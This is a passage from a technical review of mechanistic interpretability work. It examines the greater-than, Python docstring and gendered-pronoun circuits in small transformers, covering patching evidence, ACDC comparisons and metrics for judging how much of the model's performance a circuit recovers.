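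The number of heads is slightly uncertain. The paper lists seven, and the poster by Hanna and colleagues adds an eighth, head 6.1. The paper mentions 6.1 only as an extra head that the model uses on another type of prompt. As with IOI, whether a head is included probably depends on how large an effect the researchers require.

The seven heads still form a uniform class under the definition used here, because no published test shows any two of them reading or writing different things. But few of these tests were designed to find such differences.

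### The heads that supply the start year

In an appendix, Hanna and colleagues extended the circuit back to the input. They looked for components that affect the values of the seven heads at the position of the YY token. The most important were MLPs 0 to 3 and the first-layer heads 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5.

These heads come before any other component, so their only inputs are the token embeddings and position information. MLP 0 also depends mainly on the embeddings. The later MLPs in the group depend on the earlier ones and on head 0.1, except that MLP 2 does not depend on MLP 1. These components prepare the representation of the start year that the seven heads move to the end of the prompt.

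With this part included, the circuit scored 71.5%, which is 98.3% of the smaller version's score. The researchers gave the heads' queries the original prompts throughout, so this test supports only the account of the keys and values.

The three early heads have no role as specific as that of the seven. Patching shows where their output goes, but the paper doesn't report what each one attends to at the YY position or what it adds to the embedding. Head 0.1 is a duplicate-token head on IOI, but that doesn't help explain its effect here, because YY normally hasn't appeared before. Calling the three "early heads that affect the start year's representation" would be safer than treating them as a second uniform class.

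### ACDC's version of the circuit

Conmy and colleagues used greater-than as a test case for ACDC, their automatic circuit search. They report that it recovered all five component types in the circuit, and that all 68 connections it kept were among those found by hand. The example they show includes a path from MLP 0 through the middle-layer heads to the late MLPs.

To judge the result, Conmy and colleagues had to turn the published circuit into an exact list of 262 connections, with separate entries for each head's query, key and value. ACDC's 68 connections are about a quarter of these, so recovering every type of component is a much weaker result than recovering the whole circuit. As a compromise, they connected only the early MLPs to the queries, because all the earlier connections to the queries would have made up more than half of the circuit. On a sample of 100 prompts, this version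 of the circuit scored 72%, against 84% for the full model.

ACDC's success also depended heavily on what it was set to preserve. Conmy and colleagues ran it at many thresholds and measured how well it separated the connections in their list from the rest, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5.

| What ACDC tried to preserve | Score for connections | Score for components |
|---|---|---|
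| The model's whole output distribution (KL divergence) | 0.853 | 0.890 |
| The probability difference | 0.461 | 0.766 |

With the probability difference, the method did no better than guessing at identifying connections, although it was fairly good at identifying components. The scoring uses worst-case values between thresholds, which may explain part of the low score. Subnetwork Probing, a rival method that learns which components to keep, scored about 0.81 for connections with either metric. The 68-connection result came from a run using the probability difference at one threshold, so other settings could have given a much less convincing match.

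The comparison also isn't fully independent, because Conmy and colleagues took their prompts from the original study and used its circuit as the correct answer. ACDC's result is good evidence that the middle-layer heads and late MLPs matter on these prompts, but it provides no evidence about whether the seven heads share a role, since ACDC doesn't examine what information a connection carries.

The code library auto_circuit, which includes published circuits, bases its greater-than circuit on the ACDC code. According to its documentation, the circuit does not specify token positions. The original study distinguished the last position from the position of YY, so anyone who uses the later version to study head roles will need to restore that distinction.

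### Goodfire's replication

*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, studied greater-than again with a newer tool, the cross-layer transcoder. This separately trained network uses the input to each MLP to predict the output of that MLP and all later ones. It has a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Goodfire trained one with 589,824 features for GPT-2 small. The transcoder only approximates the MLPs, and its accuracy in predicting tokens was 59%.

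The researchers traced influential features on a single prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", and measured which end years those features promoted across about 100 start years. Several features promoted larger numbers, as expected, but they were less regular than the neurons in the original study. One promoted endings above 60 almost regardless of the start year, so it could promote 62 even after a start year of 90. Another had an effect only for start years from 6 to 14, and a third only for 11. A fourth promoted even numbers after odd start years, and a fifth promoted small numbers, which works against the task.

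The narrow features are indirect evidence of what the heads write. A feature that responds to 11 but not to 10 or 12 requires more precise information than whether the start year is early or late, and the feature for odd years requires information about the last digit. Both fit the claim that the heads write the identity of the start year. They also make the lookup-table account of the MLPs somewhat more plausible, although choosing features from one prompt could have favoured those that respond specifically to 11.

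Goodfire notes that combining many prompts might have removed some of the distracting features. It also found that several features behaved differently in ordinary text. For example, the feature limited to start year 11 on these prompts became active before a wide range of numbers under 30.

The replication's graph shows a strong flow of influence from the token "11" to the last position, which agrees with the original account, but the replication does not examine individual heads. Its detailed analysis covers only features at the last position, so it leaves out the YY position, where heads 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 have their effect.

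## Docstrings: eight heads with many roles

In the docstring circuit, eight heads fill six roles, and one head fills two of them, whereas the seven heads in the greater-than circuit share a single role. Heimersheim and Janiak (2023), in *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*, also tested their heads more individually than Hanna and colleagues did, usually by patching one head at one token position. The evidence for most of the roles is therefore better, but the docstring circuit as a whole performs less well than the greater-than circuit, and several heads outside the docstring circuit help or harm the answer in ways nobody has explained.

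### The model and the task

Neel Nanda, the interpretability researcher who supervised the project, trained the model and released it with a set of similar small ones. Its residual stream is 512 numbers wide, and he trained it on 22 billion tokens of text, about 4 billion of them Python code. The model has no MLPs, so an account of its heads doesn't leave them out, as the account of IOI did.

Heimersheim and Janiak found the task by searching Python code for places where this four-layer model predicted much better than a similar three-layer one. Docstrings were the clearest case. In their example, a function takes the arguments load, size, files and last, and its docstring describes them in the same order, each on a line that starts with ":param" and the argument's name. After the lines for load and size, the next name should be "files". The model gets about 75% of such prompts right.

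The comparison with the three-layer model was a poor guide to what the task requires. Each of the circuit's main chains of heads passes through only three layers, and the researchers later found that three-layer models with MLPs can do the task. Nanda thought the three-layer model without MLPs might have had too little capacity or training data.

### Ruling out simpler strategies

A model could reach "files" in at least three ways:

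- It could follow the order of the definition: find the argument in the previous docstring line, see which argument comes after it in the definition, and predict that one. Heimersheim and Janiak call this docstring induction.
- It could count lines, and predict the third argument on the third line.
- It could rule out the arguments that have already occurred twice and prefer the earliest of the rest, much as GPT-2 small rules out the repeated name on IOI.

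To isolate docstring induction, the researchers added filler arguments to the definition. With "oil" and "lemon" as invented fillers, the prompt might look like this:

```
def port(self, oil, lemon, load, size, files, last):
    """sea tree town

    :param load: road wind
    :param size: coat bird
    :param
```

Counting lines now gives "load", and ruling out repeats gives "oil". Only docstring induction still gives "files". A random guess among the six arguments would be right 17% of the time.

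These prompts are harder for the model, which predicts the right argument 56% of the time. Heimersheim and Janiak are quite certain that it uses at least docstring induction and line counting to some degree, although either should be enough on an ordinary docstring. Their circuit therefore explains one of the model's methods, on prompts where the others don't work.

### The metric and the three contrast prompts

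The metric, a strict form of logit difference, is the logit of the right answer minus the highest logit among all the wrong argument names, including those in the contrast prompts. After every patch, the researchers checked again which wrong name had the highest logit. The full model averages about 0.5, which makes the right answer roughly 1.6 times as probable as the most probable wrong name on a typical prompt.

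All the patching experiments used 50 prompts with random argument names and three kinds of contrast prompt.

| Contrast prompt | What it changes in the example | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Random answer | "files" in the definition | The identity of the answer |
| Random definition | "load" and "size" in the definition | The link between "size" and the argument after it |
| Random docstring | "load" and "size" in the docstring | The identity of the last argument described |

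For each one, the researchers first patched the residual stream at every layer and position to find where the missing information was. They then patched every head at every position to find which heads moved it.

All three contrast prompts keep the same frame of brackets, commas and ":param" markers, so they cannot reveal heads that make the model expect an argument name, or heads whose output depends only on the frame or on position. The researchers therefore had to find two of the circuit's eight heads, 0.2 and 0.4, in other ways.

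The choice of replacement words also mattered. At one point the researchers replaced "param" with "arg", assuming the two were equivalent, and got confusing results because the model treats "param" specially.

### One prompt, token by token

The circuit has to connect "size" in the docstring with "files" in the definition. On the example, it works as follows:

1. In layer 0, head 0.5 transforms the embeddings of "size" and "files". At "size" in the docstring, head 0.2 records that "param" came just before. Head 0.4 supplies rough information about how far along the prompt each token is.
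2. In layer 1, at the comma after "size" in the definition, head 1.4 attends to "size" and copies its identity to the comma.
3. Also in layer 1, at the final "param", head 1.4 attends to "size" in the docstring and copies its identity there.
4. In layer 2, at "files" in the definition, head 2.0 attends to the comma and copies the record of "size" from it. The position of "files" now also carries the information that "size" came before.
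5. In layer 3, at the final "param", heads 3.0 and 3.6 form a query from the record made in step 3. It matches the key at "files", which carries the record made in step 4. The two heads attend to "files" and copy it, which raises its logit.

This is induction over arguments instead of tokens. An ordinary induction head needs one earlier head to record the previous token, but here a comma separates the two arguments, so information about the previous argument takes two steps to reach "files". The circuit uses all three kinds of composition. Head 1.4 affects the values of 2.0 and the queries of 3.0 and 3.6, and 2.0 affects the keys of 3.0 and 3.6.

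The residual stream experiments support this sequence. When the researchers changed the definition, the information that mattered was at "size" before layer 1. Before layer 2 it was mostly at the comma, although "size" still mattered, and before layer 3 it was at "files". The model depended much more on "size" than on "load", and changing "load" in the docstring had no effect.

"Size" also occurs in the docstring, followed by a colon and a description, and the account still doesn't explain why the model never copies from there. The contrast prompts can't show why, because copying from there would be equally wrong on all of them.

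### The evidence for each role

Patching shows that a head's output matters at a particular position, but claims about what the head reads are often based on its attention pattern.

| Head | Role | What interventions show | What rests on attention patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0, 3.6 | Argument movers | Their output at the final "param" matters under all three contrast prompts | That these two heads read the answer from "files" |
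| 1.4, at the comma | Fuzzy previous-token head | Its output matters when the definition changes | That it reads "size" in the definition |
| 1.4, at the final "param" | Induction head | Its output matters when the docstring changes | That it reads "size" in the docstring |
| 2.0 | Fuzzy previous-token head | Its output at "files" matters when the definition changes | That it reads the comma |
| 0.2 | Fuzzy previous-token head | It matters in a quick test that replaced the second "param" | That it records the previous token for 1.4 |
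| 0.4 | Source of position information | Swapping its attention reverses a preference of 1.4 | That its attention scores are nearly constant |
| 0.5 | Transforms the current token's embedding | Forcing it to attend only to the current token does little harm | Nothing essential |
| 1.2 | Turns the argument movers away from the docstring | Changing its attention changes that of 3.0 | Why its attention differs between definition and docstring |

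Heimersheim and Janiak base each head's role on more than attention patterns. Their evidence for head 0.2 comes almost entirely from attention patterns, though, and they say they are less confident about its role.

The argument movers resemble the name movers on IOI, but they are less selective. They attend to all the argument names and give the right one only about twice as much attention as the others, which fits the model's modest logit difference. The post doesn't report the copying test that Wang and colleagues ran on the name movers' value and output matrices. Heads 3.0 and 3.6 are still the best candidates for a uniform class in this circuit, because they read from the same place, write to the same place and respond to head 1.2 in similar ways.

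The three fuzzy previous-token heads have less in common. The researchers call them fuzzy because they attend to the last few tokens, and sometimes the current one, instead of only the one before. They share this attention pattern, but different components use their outputs. Head 0.2 supplies the keys of 1.4, 1.4 supplies the values of 2.0, and 2.0 supplies the keys of the argument movers. Head 0.2 also attends differently for certain tokens, including "param".

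### Switching head 1.4 between two roles

The patching results leave open whether 1.4 is doing the same thing at the comma and at the final "param". Heimersheim and Janiak tested this with very short prompts of the form

S | A | B | C | S

after a marker for the start of the text. A, B and C are different random words, and S is the same token both times. From the second S, a pure induction head would attend to A, because A followed the first S. A pure previous-token head would attend to C. The researchers changed only S and looked at where 1.4 attended.

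| Token used as S | Where 1.4 attends from the second S | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| "param" | Mainly A | Induction |
| A new line and six spaces | Mainly A | Induction |
| A comma | Mostly itself and the few tokens before | Fuzzy previous-token |
| An equals sign | Much the same, with less attention to itself | Fuzzy previous-token |
| Most other words, such as "lemon" | Only the start marker | Apparently inactive |

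The new line with six spaces introduces an argument in another style of docstring, which explains why it works like "param".

However, 1.4 must respond to more than the current token, because it behaved like an induction head again when the researchers used commas as S and replaced C with an equals sign. It probably does this through composition with heads in layer 0. The researchers think the induction behavior helps with default values, as in "size=None, files=...". At the comma after "None", a previous-token head would attend to the default value, whereas an induction head would attend to the argument's name, which follows the previous comma.

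This is good evidence that head 1.4 has two attention patterns, because the prompts differ only in the tokens the researchers chose to change. But it shows only where the head attends. The evidence that the docstring task needs both patterns comes from patching at the two positions. The head's value and output matrices are the same in both roles, and it copies the identity of "size" each time. The roles differ in how the head finds "size" and in which heads use the result (head 2.0 in one role and the argument movers in the other).

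A broader description might cover both roles, since head 1.4 always finds the most recent argument name on these prompts. Heimersheim and Janiak did not test that description, and the head's behaviour on general text is more varied. Using two labels is safer because each corresponds to a separate patching result.

### Testing where head 0.4 gets its position information

Both "load" and "size" follow a "param" in the docstring, so a simple induction head would attend to them equally from the final "param". Head 1.4 attends much more strongly to "size", which is correct because "size" is on the more recent line. The head must therefore have some information about the order of the lines.

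Head 1.4's attention seems to depend little on the position information that the model adds to each token's embedding. When Heimersheim and Janiak swapped this information between "load" and "size" before it reached the head, its attention barely changed. The result was much the same when they swapped it for the whole line, and when they allowed for position information that could have leaked through other layer-0 heads.

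The other possible source is the causal mask, the rule that a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Head 0.4 has roughly constant attention scores, with the start marker by far the most prominent. As a simplified model, suppose that the marker always has the score b and every other token the score s. From position n, the marker's share of the attention is

eᵇ / (eᵇ + (n − 1) · eˢ)

The share falls as n grows, because attention is split among more tokens. For example, if eᵇ is 20 times eˢ, the share is 50% at position 21 and 33% at position 41. The head's output changes with the share, so later heads can use that output to tell roughly where a token is.

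To test this, the researchers compared four runs:

1. the original prompt
2. the same prompt with the position embeddings of "load" and "size" swapped
3. the same prompt with head 0.4's attention patterns at "load" and "size" swapped
4. the same prompt with both swaps

Swapping head 0.4's attention patterns reversed head 1.4's preference, while swapping the embeddings hardly affected it. They concluded that 0.4's attention pattern was the decisive factor.

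This is the best evidence for any single role in the circuit, because the experiment changes the proposed signal directly and tests the main alternative in the same way. However, it measures head 1.4's attention, not the model's answer.

### Two duplicate-token heads with different jobs

Heads 0.5 and 1.2 attend to earlier copies of the current token, and the researchers call them duplicate-token heads. On IOI, heads with this label signal that a name has occurred before, but neither of these heads does quite that.

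Head 0.5 is important at "size" and "files" in the definition and at "size" in the docstring, where patching it changes the logit difference by up to 1.1, more than twice the full model's average score. But when Heimersheim and Janiak forced 0.5 to attend only to the current token at every position in the prompt, the logit difference fell by less than 0.1. The head usually attends to earlier copies of the token, but this makes little difference because a copy has the same embedding apart from position. Its main job is to transform the embedding into a form that later heads use, which is not the role its attention pattern suggests.

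Head 1.2 has a smaller effect and a more complicated explanation. When the researchers varied where it attended, only the amount of attention to the start marker mattered. Changing that amount at "size" in the docstring changed how much 3.0 attended to "size" there. They propose that because a docstring argument has an earlier copy in the definition, 1.2 divides its attention among the current token, the copy and the start marker. In the definition it has fewer places to attend, so it attends more to the marker. The argument movers can use this difference to avoid copying a name from the docstring.

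Patching head 1.2 lowered the logit difference by 0.12 at the docstring arguments and by 0.20 at "files" in the definition, but raised it by 0.05 at "load" and "size" in the definition. The head therefore does more than reduce attention to the docstring, because its largest effect is to make "files" easier to find. The researchers also expect it to increase attention to the definition, and they regard its contribution as supporting rather than essential.

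### What the eight heads recover

To test the circuit as a whole, Heimersheim and Janiak replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's output on contrast prompts. The eight heads in the circuit stayed active at all positions and kept all their connections to each other.

| Heads left active | Right argument chosen |
|---|---|
| None (chance) | 17% |
| The eight heads of the circuit | 42% |
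| The eight heads and 1.0 | 48% |
| The eight heads, 1.0, 0.1 and 2.3 | 58% |
| Full model | 56% |
| Full model without 0.0 and 2.2 | 72% |

The eight heads reach three-quarters of the full model's accuracy, or 64% after subtracting chance accuracy from both the heads' and the model's scores. Heimersheim and Janiak give a lower estimate, saying that their circuit recovers "up to half" of the model's performance.

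The eleven-head circuit slightly outperforms the full model, but it leaves out heads 0.0 and 2.2, which hurt performance. A fairer comparison is with the full model without those two heads, which reaches 72%. The circuit falls short of that, so it still lacks something useful.

The descriptions of the added heads are provisional. Head 1.0 looks like another fuzzy previous-token head, and 0.1 behaves somewhat like 1.2. Head 2.3 seems to attend equally to all the arguments in the definition, which alone wouldn't help the model choose among them. Nanda suggested a contrast prompt that swaps "files" with a filler, to test whether 2.3 can distinguish the two.

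Among the harmful heads, 2.2 raises the logit difference when patched, as the negative name movers do on IOI. The researchers did not investigate it further, and they say even less about 0.0.

These heads have a large effect on accuracy. Adding 1.0, 0.1 and 2.3 to the circuit raises its accuracy by 16 percentage points, and removing 0.0 and 2.2 from the full model raises the model's accuracy by the same amount. By comparison, the eight labelled heads together raise accuracy 25 points above chance. Heads 1.0 and 2.3 also seem to matter only when most of the others are disabled, so whether a head belongs on the list depends partly on which other heads are active. The roles describe the main route to the answer, but not everything that heads contribute to it.

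### ACDC's version of the circuit

Conmy and colleagues, including Heimersheim, ran ACDC on the same model with contrast prompts that changed the argument names in both the definition and the docstring. At one threshold, ACDC kept 34 connections and five of the eight published heads (0.5, 1.4, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.6). It also kept 1.0, which Heimersheim and Janiak had added only to improve performance, and showed for the first time how that head connects to the others.

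ACDC left out heads 0.2, 0.4 and 1.2. The contrast prompts keep the information that 0.2 and 0.4 carry, so leaving them out is not evidence against their published roles. Head 1.2 has a small effect and reappeared in larger circuits.

The two circuits have good overlap, but that doesn't mean either works well. Heimersheim and Janiak had no software for testing individual connections in 2023, so they tested only the set of heads. Conmy and colleagues also tested the connections.

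| Circuit | Connections | Mean logit difference | KL divergence from the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0.48 | 0 |
| The eight heads with all their connections | 464 | −0.62 | 0.83 |
| The published circuit with only its proposed connections | 37 | −1.6 | 1.1 |
| ACDC, preserving KL divergence | 34 | −1.7 | 1.2 |
| ACDC, preserving logit difference | 98 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| ACDC, preserving KL divergence at a lower threshold | 258 | 0.58 | 0.33 |

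A negative score means that, on average, a wrong argument ranks above the right one. With only the 37 proposed connections, the right answer is about a fifth as probable as the most probable wrong one on a typical prompt. The diagram may show the most important connections, but they are not enough to do the task. The 98-connection circuit comes much closer to the full model's performance with about a fifth as many connections as the eight-head version, so the missing performance depends on connections that the diagram leaves out.

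ACDC matched the published connections better when it preserved logit difference than when it preserved KL divergence, the reverse of the result on greater-than. Using zeros instead of output from contrast prompts gave a larger circuit with a logit difference of about −2.9. This version of ACDC merged token positions, so it could not distinguish the two roles of head 1.4.

### Other tests of recovery

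*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) applied three statistical tests to the docstring circuit. Equivalence requires the circuit and the full model to be about equally likely to score higher on a prompt. Independence requires the model's scores without the circuit to be unrelated to the full model's scores. Minimality requires every connection in the circuit to matter more than connections added at random.

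The docstring circuit passed the minimality test and failed the other two, while the IOI and greater-than circuits failed all three. This fits the earlier results that the proposed connections are useful, but that heads and connections outside the circuit also carry information about the task.

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) examined how much the docstring circuit's score depends on how researchers disable the rest of the model. They compared disabling whole heads with disabling individual connections, and using contrast output with using average output. They also tested the circuit at all token positions and at only those in the published account.

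When they disabled individual connections, the circuit did significantly better with average output than with contrast output. This is probably because contrast output contains particular wrong names that compete with the right answer, while an average blurs them together. Neither score is the one correct measure of the circuit because, as Miller and colleagues argue, the method of disabling components partly defines the task. The circuit has to supply the right name in both versions, but with contrast output it must also overcome the competing wrong names.

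Restricting the circuit to the published positions lowered its scores considerably, whether the researchers disabled heads or connections. They infer that its heads contribute significantly at other positions too. If so, a description such as "2.0 copies the record of 'size' to 'files'" covers only part of what that head does. The probability of the right answer also varied widely between prompts, so an average score can hide many prompts that the circuit explains badly.

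*Docstring official*, the auto_circuit documentation for this circuit, notes that the original post did not specify some positions. Its code also contains a few guesses about connections, although Heimersheim reviewed the positions and found them reasonable. In the whole-head version, the code places head 0.4 at the final "param", whereas the swapping experiment concerned its output at "load" and "size" in the docstring. This probably has little effect on recovery, because the contrast prompts hardly change what 0.4 writes, but it could mislead someone who uses the code to look up the head's role.

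Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, later tested whether recovery scores can at least rank circuits correctly. They started with a 24-connection version of the docstring circuit and made altered versions of the same size by swapping some of its connections for others. For each pair of circuits, they checked whether the one with the better KL divergence score also reproduced the model's answers better on new prompts. The table gives the share of pairs in which the worse circuit had the better score.

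| Replacement for everything outside the circuit | Original against altered | Altered against altered |
|---|---|---|
| Output from another prompt | 8.7% | 5.6% |
| Average output | 14.0% | 12.7% |
| Zeros | 29.3% | 18.6% |

The errors with averages and zeros arose partly because Geng and colleagues always used output from other prompts to measure how well a circuit reproduced the model's answers. Some errors occurred even when the score also used output from other prompts, but those were usually small. When the score favoured the wrong circuit in a pair of altered circuits, that circuit matched the model's answers 1.5 percentage points less often than the other on average, compared with 5.5 points when the score used zeros.

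*CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding and evaluating circuits, reports results for several ways of disabling components. It would be sensible to do at least the same for the docstring circuit, because its 42% figure comes from a single method applied to whole heads at every position.

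## Gendered pronouns: a circuit with few named roles

Heimersheim and Janiak worked out the docstring circuit one head at a time. For gendered pronouns, ACDC found the circuit first and people interpreted it afterwards. Their interpretation covers five heads, and MLPs perform much of the circuit's computation.

### A hackathon project built on ACDC

Chris Mathwin and Guillaume Corlouer traced the circuit at a weekend mechanistic interpretability hackathon in January 2023. Their report, *Identifying a Preliminary Circuit for Predicting Gendered Pronouns in GPT-2 Small*, was rated highest among the entries for mechanistic interpretability, though it received only seven ratings. They presented it as a first account of the circuit's broad structure and said more work was needed to understand its algorithm.

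Each prompt is a statement followed by the start of a question, such as "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't". GPT-2 small should continue with "he", or with "she" if the name is Sarah.

Unlike in the IOI and docstring tasks, a head cannot produce the answer here by copying it from the prompt. The word "he" does not appear in the prompt about Dave, so the model must have learned that Dave is usually a man's name and use that to predict the pronoun.

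Mathwin and Corlouer wrote a set of prompts, marked the token positions they expected to matter, and made contrast prompts that give no clue to gender, such as "That person is a really great friend, isn't". They then chose a metric and a threshold and ran ACDC. They examined what the components were doing only after ACDC had returned a set of connections.

### From the name to the pronoun

Conmy and colleagues describe the circuit in an appendix to their ACDC paper. They ran ACDC on 100 of Mathwin and Corlouer's prompts with a threshold of 0.05. Unlike their greater-than and docstring searches, this one distinguished token positions. It had separate entries for the name, "is", the noun near the end ("friend" or "person"), and the two tokens that make up "isn't", and grouped the remaining positions together. It also separated each head's query, key and value.

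On the example, the main flow of information has three steps:

1. At "Dave", head 0.4 and MLP 0 process the name's embedding. Later MLPs at the same position, especially 3 and 5, process it further.
2. At "is", heads 4.3 and 6.0 attend to "Dave" and bring information about the name to their own position. MLP 7 then works on what they have written.
3. At the last token, heads 9.7 and 10.9 attend to "is" and write output that favours "he". MLPs 10 and 11 also contribute to the prediction.

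Surprisingly, the model first gathers the information at the verb "is", although the last token could attend to "Dave" directly. Conmy and colleagues say that simpler tools, such as saliency maps, which show how much each input word affects the output, could not have revealed the importance of MLP 7 at "is". They regard this step as early evidence for what later researchers called the summarisation motif, in which a model collects information at an intermediate token before using it.

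The search alone would show only that these connections matter on these prompts. Mathwin and Corlouer also checked where the five heads attend in a normal run of the model and used path patching to test the route through "is".

| Component | Where it acts | Proposed job | Evidence in addition to its place in the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 0.4 | Name | Helps to process the name | Attends to its own token |
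| MLPs 0, 3 and 5 | Name | Process the name | MLPs 3 and 5 have several connections |
| Heads 4.3 and 6.0 | "is" | Bring information from the name | Attend to the name; path patching supports the route through "is" |
| MLP 7 | "is" | Works on that information and passes it on | Has more incoming connections than any other component |
| Heads 9.7 and 10.9 | Last token | Read from "is" and write the pronoun | Attend to "is" |
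| MLPs 10 and 11 | Last token | Not specified | Have the largest direct effects on the output |

### Which heads have a role

The account gives heads 4.3, 6.0, 9.7 and 10.9 nearly full roles, covering what they read, what they write and where their output goes. It lists head 0.4 with MLP 0 as part of processing the name, but does not separately describe what the head adds. A head that attends only to its own token cannot move information between positions, so 0.4 may just transform the embedding, as head 0.5 does in the docstring circuit. Heimersheim and Janiak tested that role directly for 0.5, whereas the evidence for 0.4 is its usual attention pattern.

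The role of 4.3 and 6.0 is also uncertain, because "is" comes immediately after the name in these prompts. A head that always attends to the previous token would have the same attention pattern as one that attends to the subject of the sentence or to a person's name. Prompts with a few words in between, such as "So Dave from the office is a really great friend, isn't", would help distinguish these possibilities. Until someone runs that test, it is safer to say that these heads move information from the name to "is" than to say that they find the name.

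Conmy and colleagues describe heads 9.7 and 10.9 as writing the expected pronoun to the output, but they also report that MLPs 10 and 11 have the largest direct effects on that output. Both heads come early enough to feed both MLPs. They might raise the logit of "he" themselves, or they might mainly supply a signal for "male" that the MLPs turn into "he". The second possibility is plausible because the late MLPs do similar work in the greater-than task. The logit lens could show how far each head's own output favours "he" over "she", and path patching could separate its direct effect from its effect through the MLPs. The appendix gives neither result for these heads.

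In the published evidence, heads 4.3 and 6.0 look alike, and so do heads 9.7 and 10.9. The members of each pair attend to the same place and appear in the same part of the route. But the appendix doesn't report what happens when only one member of a pair is disabled, or whether both write the same information. Head 9.7 is a backup name mover in the IOI circuit, while 10.9 isn't in that circuit, which is a reason to compare them before giving them one label.

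### How much the MLPs do

Conmy and colleagues conclude that MLPs matter more than attention heads in this circuit, compared with IOI. They find important early MLPs at the name, a middle one at "is", and late ones at the end. This makes sense because the task depends on knowing something about a name as well as moving that information.

Some of this evidence is indirect. They call MLPs 3 and 5 important because several connections run into or out of them, and single out MLP 7 for its incoming connections. But the number of connections doesn't measure effect, because one strong connection can matter more than five weak ones. The count also depends on the threshold, since a higher one would remove the weak connections first. The claim about MLPs 10 and 11 is firmer because it concerns their effect on the output.

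None of the MLPs in this circuit has as specific a role as those in the greater-than circuit. The account also doesn't establish where the model converts the name "Dave" into the gender "male", which leaves the roles of heads 4.3 and 6.0 uncertain. If the conversion happens at the name itself, the two heads move a gender signal. They could instead move the name's identity, with MLP 7 computing the gender, or the conversion could be spread over several layers.

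To test whether the two heads already write gender information to "is", one could record their outputs for many names and check whether those for Dave, Paul and Mark resemble each other more than they resemble those for Mary, Lisa and Anna. Greater similarity within each gender would suggest that they do, but an intervention would still be needed to show that later components use that difference.

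### Performance and the size of the circuit

Mathwin and Corlouer's main circuit reached about 65% of the full model's performance while using about 5% of its (head, position) pairs. They also found a smaller circuit and another that outperformed the full model.

Neel Nanda, who judged the hackathon and praised the project, thought the 5% figure made the circuit look more selective than it was. Most tokens in the sentence probably don't matter for the task, so many pairs can be ruled out before the search begins. The example prompt has 10 tokens, which gives 144 × 10 = 1,440 pairs, and 5% of these is 72. If only five positions can matter, the fair total is 720 pairs, and 72 is 10% of that. Adding ten irrelevant words to the sentence would lower the 5% figure to 2.5% without changing what the model does.

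The percentage also leaves out the MLPs, so a circuit could use every MLP in the model and still contain 5% of the head-position pairs. For comparison, Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit contains 1.1% of such pairs, and they assigned each of its heads to a class. Even on a cautious count, 5% comes to dozens of pairs here, far more than the five heads Conmy and colleagues describe. The others may each have a small effect, but they have no published role.

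The circuit may have outperformed the full model because it left out components that work against the answer, as the eleven-head docstring circuit did. A search that preserves a task score tends to produce such circuits, because deleting a harmful connection raises the score and so passes the test. A better score therefore doesn't make a circuit a better description of the model, which includes the harmful components.

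Nanda considered the project's discussion of the threshold an important contribution. A role that appears at several thresholds is better supported than one that appears in a single circuit.

### What an opposite-gender name would isolate

Nanda's other main objection was to the contrast prompt, which replaces the name with "That person". He suspected that much of the circuit detects that a pronoun comes next and finds the name, with some extra work to look up the name's gender and choose a pronoun. Removing the name therefore disrupts the search for a name as well as the information about gender. He would have used a name of the opposite gender instead.

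Three invented heads show the difference. The last two columns indicate whether patching from each contrast prompt could find them.

| What the invented head signals | After "Dave" | After "That person" | After "Sarah" | Found with "That person" | Found with "Sarah" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The subject has a personal name | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| The subject's gender | Male | Unknown | Female | Yes | Yes |
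| The sentence ends in a question | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

With "That person", the first two heads both look important, and the result doesn't distinguish between them. With "Sarah", only the second looks important. The third head goes undetected in both cases. The "That person" prompt also ends in "isn't", so it still gives the model a reason to expect a pronoun, but it may change how strongly the model expects "he" or "she" in particular.

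The better experiment would go as follows:

1. Pair "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't" with "So Sarah is a really great friend, isn't", using names with the same number of tokens so that every later word keeps its position.
2. Measure the logit of "he" minus the logit of "she". It should be positive for Dave and negative for Sarah.
3. Run the Dave prompt and replace one head's output at one position with its output from the Sarah prompt. If the score moves towards "she", the head carries information that affects the choice of gender.
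4. Repeat this separately for the head's query, key and value.
5. Repeat the whole search with "That person". Components that matter only in this second search are candidates for recognising or finding a name.
6. As a control, replace Dave with Paul. This changes the name but not the gender, so a head that carries only gender should have little effect.

The last step is necessary because Dave and Sarah also differ in spelling and in how common they are. Using many pairs of names would help for the same reason. The opposite-gender search would be a poor replacement for the original in explaining the whole task, because it would miss the heads that find the name. Used together, the two searches could split the present circuit into parts.

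### A connection through the key

The contrast prompt could also explain a result that surprised Nanda. In his comments on the project, he highlighted the claim that the name affects "is" through a value and that "is" then affects the last token through a key. That would mean information about the name at "is" makes the later heads attend to that token, which would be odd if they only had to collect the gender. Nanda guessed that some grammatical circuit was involved.

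Conmy and colleagues instead emphasize value-composition, through which heads 4.3 and 6.0 reach 9.7 and 10.9 by way of MLP 7. In their account, the information at "is" therefore determines what the later heads move. They mention key-composition earlier in the circuit, where head 0.4 and MLP 0 affect both the keys and the values of 4.3 and 6.0. After the judging, the hackathon team corrected a typing error in its information-flow graphs, which might account for the difference. Both accounts could also be right, since they may describe different runs of ACDC.

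The opposite-gender test would help show what the key at "is" encodes. If it encodes only that a named person comes just before "is", replacing Dave's key with Sarah's should have little effect, while replacing it with the key from "That person" should weaken the later heads' attention to "is". Replacing the value should have an effect in both cases. If replacing the key with Sarah's also has an effect, gender itself affects where the heads attend, and their role is more complicated than reading a stored answer. Nanda also wanted to see the attention patterns on both kinds of prompt and how patching the key connections changed them.

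### Later studies of gender in language models

Later researchers used other methods to look for the components behind gendered predictions. *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias in an English Language Model* (Chintam, Beloch et al., 2023) also used GPT-2 small. *GKnow* and *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi et al., 2026) used larger models.

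| Study | Models | Typical prompt | Contrast | Findings about heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
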